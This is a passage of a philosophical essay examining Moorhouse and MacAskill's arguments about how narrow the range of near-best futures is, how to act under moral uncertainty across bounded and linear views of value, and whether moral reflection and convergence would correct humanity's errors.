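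Moorhouse and MacAskill add that uncertainty about the best uses is alone enough to support their claim in expectation. If there is a 99% chance that the best use is twice as good as an ordinary one, and a 1% chance that it is 1,000 times as good, then on average it is about 12 times as good. This is a strong reason to look for better uses, but there would still be a 99% chance that ordinary uses achieve half of what is possible.

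### A limit on the value of the whole universe

Bounded views avoid the conclusion that a perfect galaxy is almost worthless compared with what is possible. The most natural bounded view limits the value of the universe as a whole. However, if there is already much value elsewhere, this view behaves almost exactly like a linear one.

Suppose the value of the universe is x/(1 + x), where x is the number of star systems of flourishing life anywhere in it. If B of these exist beyond our reach and humanity adds h more, humanity raises the value of the universe by

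h / ((1 + B)(1 + B + h)).

When B is much larger than h, the denominator hardly changes as h grows, so doubling the number of flourishing star systems almost exactly doubles the value they add. The table gives humanity's contribution as a fraction of the most it could add by filling all 10²² reachable stars.

| Flourishing star systems beyond our reach | Humanity fills one star system | Humanity fills a tenth of its stars | Humanity fills half of its stars |
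|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 10²² | 2 × 10⁻²² | 0.18 | 0.67 |
| 10²⁴ | 1 × 10⁻²² | 0.10 | 0.50 |

One common-sense utopia gets halfway to the best feasible future if nobody else exists, but achieves almost nothing if there are 10²⁴ flourishing star systems elsewhere. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the second case is closer to the truth. On leading theories, the observable universe is a tiny part of the whole, which may be infinite, so there are very probably a vast number of other civilisations.

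Something similar happens to the view that only average wellbeing matters. If N people have an average wellbeing of c, adding n people with a wellbeing of w changes the average by

n(w − c) / (N + n).

When N is very large, the denominator is almost the same whatever we do, so the best option is the one with the largest n(w − c), just as on a critical-level view with a level of c. Tarsney and Thomas (2024), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, prove this and similar results for several other theories, and argue that the actual population unaffected by our choices may be large enough for these results to matter in practice. Someone who adopts the average view because they don't want size to matter may therefore find that it matters a great deal, since having more descendants is better if they would be happier than the average inhabitant of the universe.

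The bounded view awkwardly makes the importance of our future depend on civilisations we can never affect. If the universe already contains infinite goods, its value is at the limit and nothing we do makes any difference.

Uncertainty about other civilisations also weakens the argument that this view is linear in practice. On the function above, filling all our stars adds nearly 1 if there is nothing of value elsewhere, but only 5 × 10⁻²³ if there are 10²² flourishing star systems beyond our reach. If someone goes by expected value and thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that we are alone, that possibility counts for far more in their decision than the possibility that we are not. A single common-sense utopia then still gets them about halfway to the best they can expect. The view is close to linear in practice only for someone who is almost completely certain that a great deal of value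 exists elsewhere.

### Whether the standard is too demanding

Forethought's summary of the essay describes a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a truly best future and a 90% chance of extinction in a few hundred years. The extinction would come too late to kill anyone alive today. Few people would take the gamble, and Moorhouse and MacAskill say that their own intuitions are strongly against it. If almost everyone prefers the utopia, it may seem perverse to say that it falls far short of the best future.

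Preferring the utopia to this gamble means giving it a value above 0.1. That preference counts heavily against linear views, on which the utopia is worth almost nothing. But to consider the utopia mostly great, one would also have to prefer it to every gamble with a less than 50% chance of the best future. Someone who would refuse the 10% gamble but accept a 40% one values the utopia at between 0.1 and 0.4, and so agrees that it lacks most of the possible value. I suspect that many people would refuse the 40% gamble too.

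Moorhouse and MacAskill conclude that the intuition is mistaken, partly because a future that looks wonderful could contain any of the errors described above. This is a good reason in the case of wellbeing, since we might rate the utopia lower if we learned that its happiness was of the wrong kind. It is less convincing in the case of scale, because we already know how small the utopia is when we prefer it to the gamble.

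They also argue that it is hard to find a plausible theory that supports the intuition. The theory would need a low limit on the value humanity can add, and would have to subtract bads from goods before applying the limit, which leads to the problems discussed earlier. But linear views favour gambles like this one, which is a serious problem too. Every theory in population ethics conflicts with some strong intuition, so such a conflict isn't enough to rule out either a bounded view or a linear one.

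Their third argument is psychological. People often think that their life would be almost perfect if they had one more thing, but once they have it they want something else. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the inhabitants of common-sense utopia would likewise soon see how much better things could be. MacAskill compares our idea of utopia to Cockaigne, the medieval land of plenty where everyone stayed young and could eat as much as they liked. Medieval peasants would probably think that people in rich countries now live there, yet our society is far from perfect.

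The comparison should make us less confident that we can recognise a near-best future. But common-sense utopia is by definition free of many flaws we see in rich societies, such as war and the mistreatment of farm animals. Our tendency to raise our expectations also doesn't show that the higher expectations are right, since someone who always wants more may be underrating what they have.

Ranking the gamble higher does not commit anyone to taking it. This answers the charge that linear views require recklessness, but not the original objection, because the people who prefer the utopia think it is better, not merely safer to choose.

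The standard also affects less extreme decisions. In a comment on his post, MacAskill writes that if value is linear in resources, the usual worry about autocracy, that the wrong person might be in charge, is not a great argument against it outside our solar system. A realistic chance of a near-best future would be worth more than a guaranteed but merely acceptable one. He says he is torn about centralisation and shares the presumption in favour of liberal, decentralised societies. Still, if the linear standard is wrong, acting on it could mean giving up a very good future for a gamble that isn't worth taking.

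### Futures that nobody can rank

The value scale assumes that, for any two gambles, either one is better or they are equally good. Moorhouse and MacAskill call this "a very substantive assumption" and say that it needs further work. It seems especially doubtful for futures as different as a world of happiness machines and a world of poets and scientists. One might think that neither world is better, and still think so after making the machines slightly happier. If that is right, the two worlds were not equally good to begin with, because the improvement would then have made the world of machines better.

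Common-sense utopia may be hard to place on the scale for the same reason. Suppose it is better than any gamble with less than a 20% chance of the best future, worse than any gamble with more than a 90% chance, and neither better nor worse than the gambles in between. There would then be no fact about where its value lies between 0.2 and 0.9, so the claim that it is mostly great would be neither true nor false.

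If many futures are like this, that somewhat weakens both the claim that few futures are mostly great and the claim that a wide range are. But some errors would still be bad on every reasonable comparison. For example, a universe of machines that feel nothing is much worse than common-sense utopia, even if nobody can say exactly how good the utopia is. Some people deny that one future can be impartially better than another, so the scale doesn't apply to their view.

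### Good futures with low scores

In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, an online question-and-answer session, Moorhouse warns that describing a future as a hundred-thousandth as good as the best can misleadingly make it sound barren or neutral. Common-sense utopia could have such a score and still contain more joy, freedom and discovery than all of history so far. If it lasted only 10,000 years, and people lived 100 years each, ten trillion people would have wonderful lives.

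Missing the best future is a disaster only in comparison with what we could have had. Whether it should trouble us as much as an actual catastrophe depends partly on what we owe to people who might never exist. Someone who thinks we have no duty to fill distant galaxies with people can agree that doing so would be better, without seeing a civilisation that stays at home as a failure.

In the same thread, a reader named Rafael accepts that only a narrow range of futures is close to the best, but doubts that we should aim for it. He suggests that society is less like an expedition to an island than a ship already drifting through better and worse waters. If we will probably miss the island, it may be wiser to improve the ship and steer towards a region that is very good and easy to stay in. *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures*, a critical response to the series, raises the related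 concern that the series overstates how well we can predict the effects of our actions on the distant future, which matters more the narrower the target is.

Moorhouse agrees that the plan with the best chance of a great future could have a worse expected result than a more modest one, for example if it meant giving someone enormous power and hoping they used it well. He hopes that aiming for great futures and gradually improving ordinary ones will mostly involve the same steps, such as preventing extreme concentrations of power. Rafael replies, citing the philosopher Gerald Gaus, that the nearest improvement sometimes lies in the opposite direction from the ideal. A society in that position would have to decide how much of a good and reachable future to give up for a small chance of a far better one.

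## How to weigh the stakes when unsure which view is right

Moral views differ on how much of a good future to give up for a chance of a far better one, and nobody can be certain which view is correct. With other kinds of uncertainty, we consider how much an outcome matters as well as how likely it is. Homeowners insure against fire even if they think one very unlikely, because it would be so costly. It seems natural to treat moral views the same way, giving an unlikely view extra weight when the stakes would be high if it were correct.

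Stakes are hard to compare across moral views because they are large only according to some view, and different views share no common unit. Harman (2015), in *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty*, gives the example of someone who could push one person in front of a train to stop it from hitting five. Utilitarianism requires the push and Kantian ethics forbids it. To weigh the two, we would need to know whether letting five people die is as bad under utilitarianism as killing one is under Kantian ethics, and neither theory contains an answer.

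In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call two theories "unit-comparable" if we can express the difference in value between two options on one theory as a multiple of the difference between two options on the other. They recommend averaging each option's value across such theories, weighted by how likely each theory is.

The value scale gives a best feasible future the value 1 on every view, but this is only a convention and doesn't make the views comparable. Multiplying all of one view's figures by 1,000 wouldn't change what it recommends, but it would give that view 1,000 times as much influence on an average across views.

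### Three views and two options

Moorhouse and MacAskill use an example of three equally likely views to show how much depends on the choice of unit. Value has no upper or lower limit on the first view and has both on the second. On the third, it has the same upper limit as on the second but no lower limit, so the worst feasible future is enormously bad.

The table compares two options, with eutopia as the best feasible future and dystopia as the worst. The safety-focused option has a 5% chance of eutopia, a 90% chance of common-sense utopia and a 5% chance of extinction. The upside-focused option has a 70% chance of eutopia, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of dystopia.

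| | No limits | Two limits | Upper limit only | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best feasible future | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Common-sense utopia | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.53 |
| Extinction | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Worst feasible future | −1 | −1 | −10,000 | −3,334 |
| Safety-focused option | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Upside-focused option | 0.60 | 0.60 | −999.3 | −333 |

The average value of common-sense utopia is (0.0001 + 0.8 + 0.8)/3 ≈ 0.533, so it is as good as a gamble with a 53% chance of the best feasible future and a 47% chance of extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill write 54%, but their formula gives 53%.

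On average, the safety-focused option is far better, and the upside-focused option is far worse than extinction. Both results come almost entirely from the third view, on which a 10% chance of dystopia subtracts 1,000. If we average only the other two views, the upside-focused option scores higher, at 0.60 to 0.41. Giving the third view a probability of about one in 5,000 is enough to reverse this ranking, if the other two share the remaining probability equally.

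### Choosing a common unit

This average treats the gap between extinction and the best feasible future as equally important on all three views. One could instead equalise the gap between extinction and the worst future, or between the worst future and the best. Here are the average scores of the two options when the chosen gap counts as 1 on every view. Scores can be compared only within a row.

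| Gap that counts as 1 on every view | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction to best | 0.53 | −333 |
| Extinction to worst | 0.27 | 0.37 |
| Worst to best | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The upside-focused option wins on two of the three methods. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject all three because each makes the weight of a view depend on the size of the universe. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the universe we could affect is over a billion times larger than people had thought. On a view that sets no upper limit on value, this made the best feasible future vastly better. If that future still has to count as 1, everything smaller counts for less than a billionth of what it did before. Someone choosing between two ordinary policies would then have to give that view almost no weight because of a discovery about distant galaxies, which seems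 absurd.

Moorhouse and MacAskill find variance normalisation more plausible. This method starts from a background distribution, which gives a probability to each way the future might go. It then measures how widely the value each view assigns varies across those futures, and rescales the views so that they all have the same standard deviation. This is meant to give every view an equal say, so that in general no more is at stake on one than on another. With the background figures they chose, the safety-focused option comes out only slightly ahead of the other.

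That ranking is easy to change. Suppose the background distribution assigns probabilities of 10% to the best future, 50% to common-sense utopia, and a combined 40% to extinction and the worst future. Each score below is the average number of standard deviations above extinction.

| Background probability of the worst future | Safety-focused option | Upside-focused option |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 0.67 |
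| 1% | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| 0.1% | 0.67 | 0.09 |

On the view with only an upper limit, nearly all the spread comes from the worst future. If that future is rarer in the background distribution, the spread is smaller and a 10% chance of dystopia counts for more. The choice between the two options therefore depends on whether the background probability of the worst future is nearer 1% or 0.1%, and nobody knows which. The method avoids the objection from astronomy only if the background distribution stays the same when we learn how large the universe is.

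Giving every view an equal say can also distort what the views have in common. Suppose two views agree completely about humans, but only the second also counts animals. If counting animals makes the second view's values more spread out, variance normalisation shrinks all of them, so human lives count for less on that view than on the first, even though the two views agree about humans.

A third method starts from such points of agreement and compares the views in pairs. The view without limits and the view with only an upper limit both count bad things in proportion to their amount, so Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that the worst future is equally bad on both. The two limited views have the same upper limit and agree on every choice between futures better than extinction, so the best future is equally good on both. To make all three views consistent with these comparisons, we have to multiply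 every figure on the unlimited view by 10,000.

The worst future is then worth −10,000 on both views without a lower limit, and the best future is worth 10,000 on the unlimited view but still only 1 on the others. The safety-focused option averages about 167 and the upside-focused option about 1,667. This scale is attractive because common-sense utopia is worth 1 on the unlimited view and 0.8 on the other two, so the views almost agree about a society of familiar size and differ over how much a vast civilisation could add to it.

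But the unlimited view now dominates. If the only alternative were the view with two limits, giving the unlimited view a probability of about one in 30,000 would be enough to favour the upside-focused option. Infinite stakes are the extreme case, since any nonzero probability of them outweighs all finite stakes. Two views may also have several things in common, and each of those things may imply a different exchange rate between the views.

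Moorhouse and MacAskill don't push a strong conclusion, but they point out that the gap between extinction and the best future is largest on the unlimited view under both methods they take seriously, variance normalisation and pairwise comparison. When every option is better than extinction, this is some reason to give fussy views more weight. One possible reply they mention is that someone who held an unlimited view, and didn't yet know how large the world was, would want the most influence in worlds where vastly more value was possible than in ours. They might accept very little influence here in exchange.

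### Doing without a common unit

The simplest way to avoid comparing views is to act on the one you find most likely to be correct. Under this rule, known as My Favourite Theory, the size of the stakes makes no difference. If the unlimited view has a probability of 34% and the two limited views have 33% each, you would choose the upside-focused option, even though the safety-focused one is better on both limited views, which together have a probability of 66%. The choice also depends on how you count theories. If you treat the limited views as two versions of one theory, that theory becomes the favourite.

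Gustafsson, in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, argues that following your favourite theory can also lead to a sequence of choices that is worse according to every theory you find at all likely. Suppose you favour theory A on Monday and make a choice that is 1 unit better on A but 10 units worse on B. On Tuesday, you hear new arguments and come to favour B, so you make a choice that is 1 unit better on B but 10 units worse on A. Together, the two choices are 9 units worse on each theory. Gustafsson finds the same problem in other approaches that avoid comparing value between theories, in which he includes variance normalisation.

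*Moral Uncertainty* also rejects choosing whichever option is most likely to be right, and compares moral uncertainty with a medical example by the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor, Susan, thinks her patient is equally likely to have either of two conditions. Two of her three drugs would each cure one condition completely but kill a patient with the other. The third would almost cure either. Susan knows that one of the first two drugs would be better for her patient than the third, but she would be reckless to give him either of them.

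A more elaborate suggestion is to imagine a parliament of moral views. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) give each theory delegates in proportion to its probability and recommend whatever the parliament would decide. In the version they favour, an option's chance of winning equals its share of the vote, so delegates for a minority view always have something to bargain with.

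In the example, if each delegate voted for the option their own view favored, the upside-focused option would have a one-third chance of winning. Someone could then propose a compromise with a 30% chance of eutopia, a 55% chance of common-sense utopia and a 15% chance of extinction.

| | No limits | Two limits | Upper limit only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote without a bargain | 0.23 | 0.71 | −333 |
| Compromise | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

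The compromise is better on every view, so all the delegates should accept it, and nobody has to compare one column with another. But this works only because there is a third option. With just the original two, the delegates would have nothing to bargain over in a single vote, and there would be a one-third chance of an outcome that is disastrous according to the view with only an upper limit. The result also depends on the rules of bargaining, which are almost as open to dispute as a common unit.

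In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss a related idea for charitable giving. A donor who is unsure which moral theory is correct could split the money among the charities that different theories recommend, in proportion to each theory's probability. They note that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way. Splitting works best when money given to one theory's charity is merely wasted by the standards of the others. It is much less attractive if that money will fund something terrible by those standards.

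### Whether moral doubt should change what we do

All these methods assume that people's moral doubts affect what they should do. Weatherson denies this in *Running Risks Morally* (2014). He compares two women. Carla is baking a cake for a fundraiser and finds an unmarked bottle that almost certainly contains syrup but might contain arsenic. Martha would like a steak and is almost sure that eating meat is permissible. In the example, the bottle does contain syrup and eating meat is permissible. Both women also have a safe alternative, since Carla can leave out the syrup and Martha can order tofu. Weatherson thinks that Carla would act very wrongly if she used the bottle, but that Martha may eat the steak.

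His main reason is that Carla and Martha would have different motives. Carla would leave out the syrup because she cares about the people who will eat the cake. Martha, by hypothesis, is right not to put the cow's interests above her dinner, so she would refuse the steak only out of a wish to avoid wrongdoing, whatever that turns out to be. Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling this motive moral fetishism. On this view, good people care about their children, honesty and justice, and not just about doing the right thing as such. Weatherson gives a similar example about wellbeing, in which Bruce would enjoy an evening of video games with friends more than a visit to an art gallery, but suspects that "higher" pleasures might count for more. Weatherson thinks it perfectly rational for Bruce to stay with his friends.

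This is less persuasive if Martha is unsure how much the cow matters, because she could then refuse the steak out of concern for the cow, much as Carla leaves out the syrup for people who are probably in no danger. Weatherson has a stronger argument against the simplest rule of caution, that it is wrong to do anything that might be wrong when another option is certainly permissible. Anyone sure of this rule could never be slightly unsure about eating meat, because the slightest doubt would make them certain that it was wrong. But someone who averages value across views does not have to accept the rule.

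Harman objects that letting moral uncertainty guide action excuses too much. If people should act on their own moral confidence, then someone who is certain of a terrible view is right to act on it, and so is not to blame. Her example is Max, who works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people to protect its financial interests. Harman thinks he is plainly to blame, because he knows he is killing innocent people.

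In another of Harman's examples, Bob has taught his son to drive and has promised to teach his daughter. He then hears a speaker claim that teaching women to drive is gravely wrong, and becomes 10% confident that this is true. If the supposed wrong is grave enough, weighing the stakes implies that he should break his promise. Harman thinks he should teach his daughter anyway. On her view, what people should do depends on their beliefs about the non-moral facts and on which moral theory is actually true. If she is right, the puzzle of how to compare theories has no practical importance.

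*How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, a reply to Harman, argues that defenders of moral uncertainty can avoid these implications. They could, for example, weigh a moral view by how well the evidence supports it rather than by how confident someone happens to be in it. Bob would then have to ask whether the speaker's claim deserves a probability anywhere near 10%. This helps, but high enough stakes can still make even a tiny probability decisive.

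Whether anyone is to blame matters less for the value of the future. A government deciding what rights to give digital minds needs some way to choose, and it can't use the advice to follow the true moral theory until it knows which theory that is. The critics can answer that a government may be just as unsure how to weigh theories as it is about the theories themselves. This is a serious problem because, as the two options show, people who agree on how likely each view is can still reach opposite decisions.

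We can't avoid the question by being very confident, either. *Moral Uncertainty* cites research in which people who said they were 98% certain were wrong about 30% of the time. Those studies tested beliefs that researchers could check, but there is little reason to expect people's confidence to be more reliable on moral questions.

### When playing safe works

Hedging means avoiding an act because it might be seriously wrong, even though it may not be wrong at all. The blog post *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* (2012) argues that this is a reason not to kill animals for food. It grants that killing them is probably permissible, but argues that if it is wrong, it is comparable to murder, and that eating meat has no moral benefit of similar size.

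Suppose eating meat does harm L if it is wrong, giving it up costs C if it is not, and p is the probability that it is wrong. Giving it up is better on average when

p × L > (1 − p) × C.

If L is 100 times C, this is true whenever p is more than about 1%. A rough comparison is enough because the two sides are so unequal. Sometimes no comparison is needed. *Moral Uncertainty* describes Jane, who would enjoy foie gras and vegetarian risotto equally. The risotto is better if animals matter and just as good if they don't, whatever units we use.

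This kind of hedging requires a safe or nearly safe option. *Applying Moral Caution in the Face of Disagreement* argues that people often have one in decisions about vegetarianism, abortion and charitable giving. Abortion is a harder case than meat, because continuing an unwanted pregnancy can be a great sacrifice for a woman. Weatherson mentions, but does not endorse, the view that such a sacrifice could violate a duty to oneself. Moller (2011), in *Abortion and Moral Risk*, concludes that the risk of wrongdoing is a moral reason to avoid abortion, but that other reasons can override it and that it does not obviously support a ban. He was amazed that audiences' receptiveness to arguments from moral risk consistently depended on whether his main example was abortion or vegetarianism.

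A legislator has even less chance of playing safe than an individual. Weatherson points out that banning meat or abortion would seriously restrict people's freedom, perhaps without good reason, so a ban carries its own moral risk. The same goes for war and the other questions where Williams sees a possible catastrophe in either direction. He adds that hedging against one error uses resources that could have protected against another. For example, money spent on conserving the environment can't be used to feed the starving.

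Even the best available choice can lose much of the future's possible value. In the earlier example of digital minds, if they are as likely to matter as not, treating them as property preserves 0.55 of that value on average, and giving them full rights and an equal share of resources preserves 0.50. A policy of partial rights would be better only if it preserved more than 0.55 on average.

For some questions, even a middle course doesn't help. Suppose we think it equally likely that settling the stars is good and that it is bad, and use the earlier figures, on which settling a share s of the universe is worth s on the first view and 1 − 10s on the second. The average is

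0.5 × s + 0.5 × (1 − 10s) = 0.5 − 4.5s,

which is highest when nobody settles anything. Every compromise is worse on average than leaving all of space untouched, and the first view then loses everything it could have gained. A different common unit could make it best to settle everything, but an average of two views on which value changes in proportion to s is never highest only at a point in between.

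People cannot hedge against an error that nobody has thought of, so Williams suggests hedging against moral catastrophe in general, by making society better at discovering its mistakes and quicker to correct them.

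## Whether reflection would find and correct the errors

A society can get better at discovering its moral mistakes only if it can recognise them. On the hopeful view, people who look for the right answers tend to find them, so it hardly matters how few futures are close to the best. Moorhouse and MacAskill note in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that very few ways of shaping metal produce a machine that flies, but aircraft are common because engineers set out to build them. Natural selection also produced wings more than once, though only a tiny fraction of possible genomes code for them.

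However, engineers soon learn of a bad aeroplane design because the aeroplane crashes, whereas a contented civilisation gets no such warning of its moral errors.

### What people would have to believe and want

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would reach an accurate view of what makes a future good and want to bring that future about. A correct view changes little if only a few philosophers hold it, or if the people who accept it don't act on it.

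Convergence also requires people to care about doing what is best, whatever that turns out to be. Suppose Alice helps the poor and believes that this is the best thing she can do. If she would carry on even after learning that something else was better, she cares about the poor but not about doing what is best. People who lack this second concern have little reason to follow a moral argument to a conclusion they dislike. Weatherson calls this motive moral fetishism. If good people are mostly moved by other things, as he thinks, a society of good people may struggle to correct its deepest mistakes.

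If reflection reliably led people to the right view and moved them to act on it, it would hardly matter who was in charge, because even a global dictator would work out what was best and do it. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is unlikely, though they say a surprising number of people who read drafts of their essay believed it.

### Whether past moral progress will continue

The long shift towards liberal values is probably the best reason to hope that reflection would find and correct moral errors. The philosopher Michael Huemer, quoted in the blog post *Testing Moral Progress*, says the shift has gone on for millennia and affects virtually every country. It covers war, slavery, women's suffrage, torture and colonisation, and he finds it hard to think of an issue on which attitudes have moved the other way. In *A Liberal Realist Answer to Debunking Skepticism*, he argues that the best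 explanation is that liberalism is objectively correct. If people have been discovering moral truths, we might expect them to discover more.

Hopster (2020) replies that the shift is easier to explain without appealing to moral truth. Economies and technologies have become more alike, people have learned from history and made their views more consistent, and globalising societies need norms that help them cooperate. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* adds that convergence supports moral realism only if it happened for rational reasons. It can also happen for other reasons, as when a conquered people adopts its conqueror's values.

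But hope for further progress does not depend entirely on Huemer's explanation. Even if there were no objective moral facts, people could go on correcting mistakes by learning from history and reasoning more consistently. Greater consistency does not guarantee improvement, though, because someone whose beliefs conflict can always give up the better one.

Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that our own values are a product of this history, so we naturally think history has moved in the right direction. The shift may also have been an accident. If China had industrialised first, modern values might be less individualistic, and if Germany had won the Second World War, they might be far more authoritarian. Or perhaps liberal values suit economies that depend on educated workers, and could lose that advantage once machines do the work.

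People may also overestimate how much moral progress there has been. A total utilitarian could regard the move to small families as an enormous loss. If the American fertility rate had never fallen below four children per woman, over a billion people would live in the United States today.

Values may not even be converging. Jackson and Medvedev (2024), in *Worldwide divergence of values*, compared survey answers from 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022 and found that countries had drawn apart on 27 of 40 questions. The spread of national averages grew by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable and by 61% on euthanasia. Between each country's first and most recent surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in children fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

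This is compatible with a general liberal trend if countries are moving in the same direction at different speeds. *Cultures and Persons*, a review of research on cultural differences, describes an analysis in which values of personal freedom rose in almost every country sampled, and rose fastest in knowledge economies. But Pakistan's answers on obedience moved the other way. The divergence that Jackson and Medvedev found levelled off in the later surveys, and forty years is too short to tell whether the slower countries will catch up. Still, these surveys are not evidence that the world is already coming to agree.

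### Victims who cannot complain

Much past moral progress happened because the victims argued for it, protested, went on strike and built movements. Humans kill about 200 million chickens a day, and Moorhouse and MacAskill note that chickens can do none of these things. Nor can people who never come into existence, or digital minds designed never to complain.

Many people have spoken up for animals, and attitudes have improved enough that most people today would at least say they oppose cruelty. Yet the treatment of animals has become far worse. There were no factory farms in 1900, and by 2025 they killed over 70 billion land animals a year. Sympathy seems to have been too weak to outweigh the appeal of cheap meat when the animals could apply no pressure themselves.

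The largest moral errors in a long future would probably concern digital minds or people who never exist, and nobody can count on these victims to speak up. This makes past moral progress much weaker evidence that reflection would correct such errors.

### Reflection with better advice

People with very different outlooks already agree on the value of health, wealth and freedom. Much of their remaining disagreement may be about facts. Two people can differ over whether to legalise euthanasia, for example, only because they expect different consequences. Advanced AI could settle many factual disputes and expose errors of reasoning. Bostrom has speculated that the human brain is so unsuited to philosophy that even our greatest philosophers can barely do it. If he is right, better minds might quickly solve problems that have gone unsolved for centuries.

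Moorhouse and MacAskill expect AI to help a good deal with facts and logic, but doubt that it would bring people to the same moral view. As with the theories of wellbeing, views that agree about health and wealth may disagree once people have plenty of both. People have done very little moral reflection so far, so their views have had little chance to diverge. Small differences could grow with more reflection, much as two walkers who leave the same spot in directions ten degrees apart are less than two metres apart after ten metres, but about 17 miles apart after 100 miles.

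People may also not want advice on whether their moral views are wrong. Politicians usually choose advisers who share their outlook, and ask them only how to carry it out. A believer could tell an AI to reason only within the faith. If you learned that, after countless years of reflection, you would no longer think your partner's interests deserved special weight, you would probably still buy your partner a birthday present. Hearing the arguments might not change your mind, just as no explanation could have made a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC care about online privacy.

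Wealth might help, since people who have all the luxuries they can use may spend more on others. But today's billionaires give away only around $50 billion a year, about 6% of the $800 billion that their roughly $16 trillion would yield at a 5% return. Future people could be vastly richer, but some might still want more for themselves, such as galaxies to collect.

The comparison with walkers assumes that nothing draws them back together. If good arguments lead people towards the same conclusions, more reflection should bring their views closer, wherever they start.

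### The dilemma about moral truth

Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most people would probably not end up acting on the correct view, whether or not there is an objective moral truth.

If there is a correct morality, people have something to converge on, but it may be far from anything they now want, and most might find it weird or even alien. Some philosophers think that believing an act is wrong always gives a person some motive to avoid it. If so, people may prefer not to find out what morality demands, much as they might avoid a lecture about giving to charity. Other philosophers think a person can sincerely believe an act is wrong and not care, in which case the whole world could learn the truth and ignore it.

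This half of the dilemma depends on how strange the moral truth is. Realism does not imply that it is strange, and Huemer thinks it is liberalism, which many people already like. People can also get used to strange ideas. The idea that nobody may own slaves would have astonished many of our ancestors, but most people today accept it without a long argument because they grew up with it. A demanding moral truth could spread over generations in the same way if nothing made people's values permanent first. A truth that required humanity to replace itself with happiness machines would be much harder to get used to.

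If there is no objective moral truth, and the correct view for each person is what they would think after ideal reflection, people are less likely to find their correct view alien, but they have less reason to agree with each other. Even two people who became classical utilitarians would have to agree on which experiences are best and which physical structures produce them most efficiently. Others would have to agree on how to trade one good against another, or how quickly additional amounts of a good lose value. People might also reflect in different ways, for example by giving different weight to simple theories and intuitions. Moorhouse and MacAskill think shared human preferences are far too weak to settle all of this, and compare the task to two people picking the same needle out of an astronomical haystack.

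Suppose two people have a 90% chance of agreeing on each of ten such questions, independently of the rest. The chance that they agree on all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the chance is 50% for each question, the chance of agreeing on all ten falls to about 0.1%. As with Williams's calculation, the result depends heavily on the assumption of independence.

The remaining disagreement also has to lose much of the future's value, which it does if each person's ideal view is fussy. But MacAskill expects that, in a world with almost no convergence, his reflective preferences would be closer to common sense. If other people's were too, many of them might consider the same common-sense utopia mostly great, even if they never agreed on a theory. The second half of the dilemma therefore applies most strongly to people whose preferences would still be fussy after reflection.

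Many people expect humans to converge with one another but not with aliens or AI systems. Moorhouse and MacAskill find this middle position less plausible than either extreme. If the target is very narrow, human nature is too weak to guide everyone to it, and anything strong enough, such as a decisive argument, would probably guide other minds there too. If the target is wider, the middle position seems quite reasonable, since humans have a lot in common.

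MacAskill once thought that, if humanity survived, the future's expected value was less than 1% of what it could be. After considering these arguments, and others about bargaining between people who never converge, he now puts it at 5–10%.

### Williams's advice

A society can correct one grave mistake without agreeing on everything else. Williams recommends treating moral inquiry as an urgent priority. He argues that it was worth fighting wars to end slavery and stop the Holocaust, so if an unknown catastrophe of similar size is under way, we should make sacrifices on the scale of a war to find it.

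Much of the work of finding and correcting moral errors would fall outside philosophy. In one of Williams's examples, a philosopher knows that we ought to protect conscious beings, a scientist knows that dolphins are conscious, and an engineer knows how to make nets that don't harm them. Their knowledge protects dolphins only if the three combine it and persuade the fishermen, or a legislature that can regulate fishing. Williams therefore wants a society in which good ideas of every kind spread quickly. Technical knowledge alone could be dangerous, as it would have been if Genghis Khan had known how to build nuclear missiles.

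A society that discovers a moral mistake may lack the means to stop making it. If Americans decided to give up farming animals, half a million workers in meat processing would need new jobs, farmers would have to plant different crops, and households would have to learn to eat differently. A society may also owe compensation to those it has wronged. Williams therefore thinks we should save for moral emergencies, as countries stockpile resources for military ones. He also recommends designing things to be easy to change. Many American towns are usable only by car, so people would have to rebuild them almost completely if they found a strong moral reason to give up private cars.

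Laws can be inflexible too. In 1861, hoping to prevent a civil war, Congress passed the Corwin Amendment, which would have denied the federal government the power to abolish slavery and ruled out any later amendment on the matter. The states did not ratify it. Williams thinks even supporters of slavery should have opposed it, because they might have turned out to be wrong. He prefers sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless people who have lived with it renew it.

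But flexibility makes both good and bad decisions easier to undo. A sunset clause in a ban on slavery would have given the ban's opponents regular chances to bring slavery back. Flexibility is an advantage only if people are more likely to replace a bad policy with a good one than the reverse, so its value depends on the moral inquiry that Williams also recommends.

A society can also be too vigilant. To speed up progress, Williams is willing to consider more austere lives, less privacy, schools that concentrate on the most talented children, and a health system that puts keeping people productive ahead of prolonging the lives of the old or easing their suffering. He admits that extreme measures might need reversing later. This is a serious problem, because neglecting the dying in order to look for a moral catastrophe might itself be one. Unlike a war, the emergency could also last indefinitely,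 because his argument from history would give every generation the same reason to suspect an undiscovered catastrophe.

The most cautious response would be to do as little as possible, or even to let humanity die out. Williams replies that people who lived so cautiously would fail those who need help and would also learn nothing, leaving their children as ignorant as they were.

### What correction cannot undo

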